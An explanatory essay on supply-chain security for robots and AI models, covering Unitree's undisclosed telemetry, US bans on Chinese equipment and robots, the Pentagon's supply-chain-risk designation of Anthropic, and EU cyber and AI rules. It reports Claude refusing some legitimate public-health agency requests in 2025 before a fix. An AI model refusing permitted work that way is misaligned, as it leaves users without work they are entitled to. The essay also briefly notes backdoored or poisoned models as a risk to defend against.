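In September 2025, researchers working with the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid was sending data to two fixed servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes the servers as Chinese infrastructure. The robot connected to them within five seconds of starting up.

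The researchers recorded the data for ten minutes, reading it just before the robot encrypted it. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of every joint, and a list of running services. At the robot's reporting interval, ten minutes is long enough for only two or three reports.

The more alarming claim, that the robot could be spying on its surroundings, is an inference. The G1's cameras and microphones send data over its internal network, and the robot contains software for streaming video to a cloud service. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that someone could use these channels for surveillance, but acknowledge that they couldn't confirm this from their limited inspection. Some press coverage left out that caveat. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to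 China*, for example, reported that the captured samples included audio and video.

One figure in the paper leaves the question open. The paper reports traffic to the main server of about 1.03 megabits per second, but a 4.5-kilobyte report every 300 seconds would average about 0.0001 megabits per second. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure might come from a short burst or a measurement error, but a steady stream at that rate could easily carry sound.

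Unitree disputed the researchers' account and said it doesn't collect private or sensitive data without authorisation, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. This reply doesn't really contradict what the researchers measured, since few people would consider data such as joint temperatures private, and it doesn't explain why owners weren't told about the collection. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC CTU, notes that the direct evidence comes mainly from two studies, which nobody has repeated at scale across firmware versions.

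Sending status reports to the manufacturer is not unusual. The American company Boston Dynamics also collects them from its robot dog, Spot, and tells customers so. But according to its *Spot Privacy Notice*, customers can't inspect the service logs, which stay encrypted until the company's technicians examine them. Disclosure is better than silence, but owners still have to trust the company about what the logs contain.

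### The argument for excluding suppliers by country

Two US senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, argued in March 2026 that Chinese robots could send data to China or be controlled from there (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026)). A fuller version of the argument for excluding such suppliers has four premises:

1. The supplier keeps remote access to its products after selling them.
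2. Its government can compel it to use that access.
3. Inspection can't rule out hidden functions.
4. Buyers can get adequate substitutes from other countries.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Unitree's older Go1 robot dog reportedly had hidden remote access. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes a robot dog that connected to a cloud tunnel in China and was found on the networks of MIT, Princeton and two other universities.

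An owner can cut off remote access without a ban on the product. CIIRC CTU recommends putting a G1 robot on a separate network with no direct internet connection, allowing only approved traffic and running any large AI models on a local computer. The owner loses some convenience and has to install updates more carefully. Full isolation offers more protection but prevents some of the uses people buy the robot for. Either arrangement would probably be manageable for a university laboratory but not for a family.

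The second premise is also true of China, whose National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and assist state intelligence work. But other governments have similar powers. Under a 2018 law, for instance, US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The premise therefore supports exclusion only if the buyer has particular reason to fear the supplier's government. A US military base has more reason to fear orders from Beijing than from Washington, while a European manufacturer might worry about both. The published research on Unitree does not show that the Chinese government ordered the company to do anything.

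The third premise is the hardest to dispute. Scanners miss many backdoors, and a supplier can change a product after inspection with an update. But both problems apply to suppliers in every country, so excluding one country's robots does not protect against hidden functions in the rest, or against accidental flaws that a foreign intelligence service could exploit without the maker's help.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the product. Buyers can choose from many makes of security camera, but China has about 85% of the world market for humanoid robots, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. Robots designed elsewhere often need Chinese parts. Morgan Stanley estimated that the supply chain for one version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China, according to Global Times' *Proposal by some US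 lawmakers to ban govt use*. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in this conclusion, but the estimate comes from an American bank.

The argument is therefore strongest when a sensitive site needs a product with many alternatives, such as cameras for a military base. It is much weaker when a civilian laboratory wants an affordable humanoid robot and can isolate it.

### From cameras to robots in US law

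Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment made by Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese manufacturers, for security purposes such as guarding government buildings. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system.

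The restrictions later extended to private buyers through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. It refuses approval to equipment on its Covered List of national security risks. According to FCC (2026), Hikvision and Dahua equipment has been on the list since March 2021, again for security-related uses.

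A ban on a brand is easy to evade if other companies can build its parts into their own products. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has therefore also refused devices containing certain chips and other "logic-bearing components" from listed companies. It soon barred two products because they contained parts from a Huawei subsidiary. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban, so a manufacturer has to trace its own suppliers, and a good bill of materials would help.

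The measures on robots developed much faster:

| 2026 | Measure | What it restricts | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use of Chinese humanoids and other ground robots | Proposed |
| June | Unitree added to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracts with Unitree, and from 2027 purchases through third parties | In force |
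| July | Section 163 of the House defence bill | Pentagon purchase, lease and use of humanoids linked to countries such as China | Awaiting final text |
| 28 July | FCC listing of foreign-produced advanced robots | Sale of new models to anyone in the United States | In force, with exemptions |

The account of the June listing's effects comes from The Telegraph India's *US adds BYD, Alibaba, Baidu and other tech giants*. Chen (2026) writes in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that the House bill did not restrict commercial sales, but five days after his article appeared, the FCC did. Congress had not yet released the final defence bill when Eastland reported on it in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so it was unclear whether Section 163 would survive.

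The FCC's robot rule applies to far more than Chinese suppliers. It names no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) observes that most people understand it to target China. It can also affect American companies whose products don't meet the government's standard for domestic goods, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Companies can apply for an exemption, and the Pentagon decides whether to grant it. Those exempted include a Californian maker of a robotic floor cleaner and a South Korean maker of automated vehicles (Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals*, 2026).

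Applicants for an exemption have to disclose their ownership, components, software and firmware, which could help the government discover who has access to a robot. They also have to present a plan for moving production to the United States, which may be good industrial policy but doesn't remove security flaws such as a shared key in a robot's firmware. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had exemptions for robots and other listed products by late November, and that the FCC said they had promised $4.4 billion in investment.

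The rule also leaves much of the supplier risk in place for owners of existing robots. Makers can keep selling models that the FCC approved before the listing, and Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes a notice allowing software updates until at least January 2029. Blocking updates would have left owners with unfixed flaws like those in Unitree's robots, but a supplier acting under government orders could use the same updates to do harm.

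### A domestic supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder case, because the supplier is American. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, asked the company to permit all lawful uses of them. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

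According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to back down on 24 February 2026. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat shows that the US government, like China's, might force a company to change how it supplies a product.

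Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally designated the company in early March under two laws. Anthropic was the first US company publicly designated under such laws, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). It challenged the designations separately and got opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
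| Broadest kind of harm listed | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
| Decision | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the California case, the Pentagon's main memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no evidence for this. A delivered model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public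 criticism.

The appeals court accepted a different argument about Anthropic's influence. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product's design. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the law doesn't require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

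The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The courts interpreted different laws and relied on facts about different stages of a model's development and use. Anthropic cannot control a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides how the next version will behave.

The Pentagon's concern about refusals has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A military user could have less time to wait for a fix.

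Still, a restriction the supplier announces in advance is much easier to manage than a hidden one. The Pentagon could test for it, keep using an older version or buy from a competitor. Nobody disputed that it was free to choose another supplier. Because every company that trains a model influences what it will refuse to do, it is hard to see which AI supplier would fall outside the majority's reading. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly warns that the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

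On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remains in force. Defence contractors have to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude in their Pentagon work, which is difficult if a subcontractor does not disclose that its software calls the model.

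### European duties for every supplier

The European Union relies mainly on duties that apply to suppliers from every country. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents affecting the product.

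The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to check third-party components and list at least their direct dependencies in a bill of materials. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

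The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models. Article 25 requires the company responsible for the system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the company needs to meet its obligations. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

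| | Face recognition door | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An "important" product, because the category includes biometric readers. It needs an outside assessment unless the maker fully applies recognised standards | Usually the maker's own assessment |
| AI Act | Usually not high-risk if it only controls entry. A system that identifies people as they walk past is | Potentially high-risk if the AI performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person approaches |

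The Cyber Resilience Act requires more outside scrutiny of a door reader than of most robots, even though a robot can injure someone. EU machinery law sets separate safety requirements for robots, which may replace some of those in the AI Act. A model that only chooses which box a robot arm picks up may not count as a safety component, although a backdoor in it could make the arm hit someone.

The Cyber Resilience Act would address several of the problems with ZKTeco's terminals. When a maker fixes a flaw, it will have to publish a description that lets users identify the affected products, so a notice about unspecified "minor vulnerabilities" would no longer be enough. A company that imports another maker's terminal and sells it under its own brand will take on the manufacturer's duties. However, the main duties won't cover a terminal sold before December 2027 unless somebody substantially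 modifies it later, though the reporting duties do cover older products.

Unitree would have to meet the same requirements to sell new robots in Europe. A single key shared by every robot would be hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on unauthorised access. The Act also limits the data a product processes to what its purpose requires, even if the data isn't personal, so Unitree might have to justify regular reports on joint temperatures. The rule on reporting flaws applies only when a malicious actor has exploited one, so a demonstration by researchers, such as UniBLEed, wouldn't trigger it.

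These duties protect against careless suppliers much better than against dishonest ones. A company acting under secret government orders could file all its paperwork and still misuse its update channel. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows for this by letting authorities who investigate a product consider non-technical risks, which could include a foreign government's influence over the maker. For most offices and warehouses, ordinary flaws are probably a greater danger than deliberate misuse, and these duties reduce such flaws in products from every country. A military base has good reason to exclude some suppliers in addition to relying on these duties.

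### Free and open-source components

Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that puts their code in a product it sells is responsible for that code. It must examine the component, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers and, where appropriate, share any fix it writes. Foundations and other organisations that provide lasting support for open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines.

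The AI Act makes a similar distinction. The requirement for a written agreement doesn't apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the maker of a system that identifies passers-by downloads a free embedding model, the model's publisher doesn't have to tell the maker anything about the training data. The maker still has to guard against tampering, even though no available test can prove that the model has no backdoor. If the maker can't get enough information about the model, it may have to choose a different one.

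This division is reasonable, because the company selling the product earns money from it and knows how customers will use it. Making volunteers fully liable could also lead many of them to stop publishing. But the division works less well when no company sells the finished system. A warehouse might buy an arm, install LeRobot itself and add a control model from a hub. The arm's maker would be responsible for the arm, but probably not for software that its manual only recommends. LeRobot's position is less clear, because it is free but comes from a company that sells other services. The warehouse isn't selling anything, so it wouldn't count as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, and possibly no one would have a legal duty to check how the parts work together.
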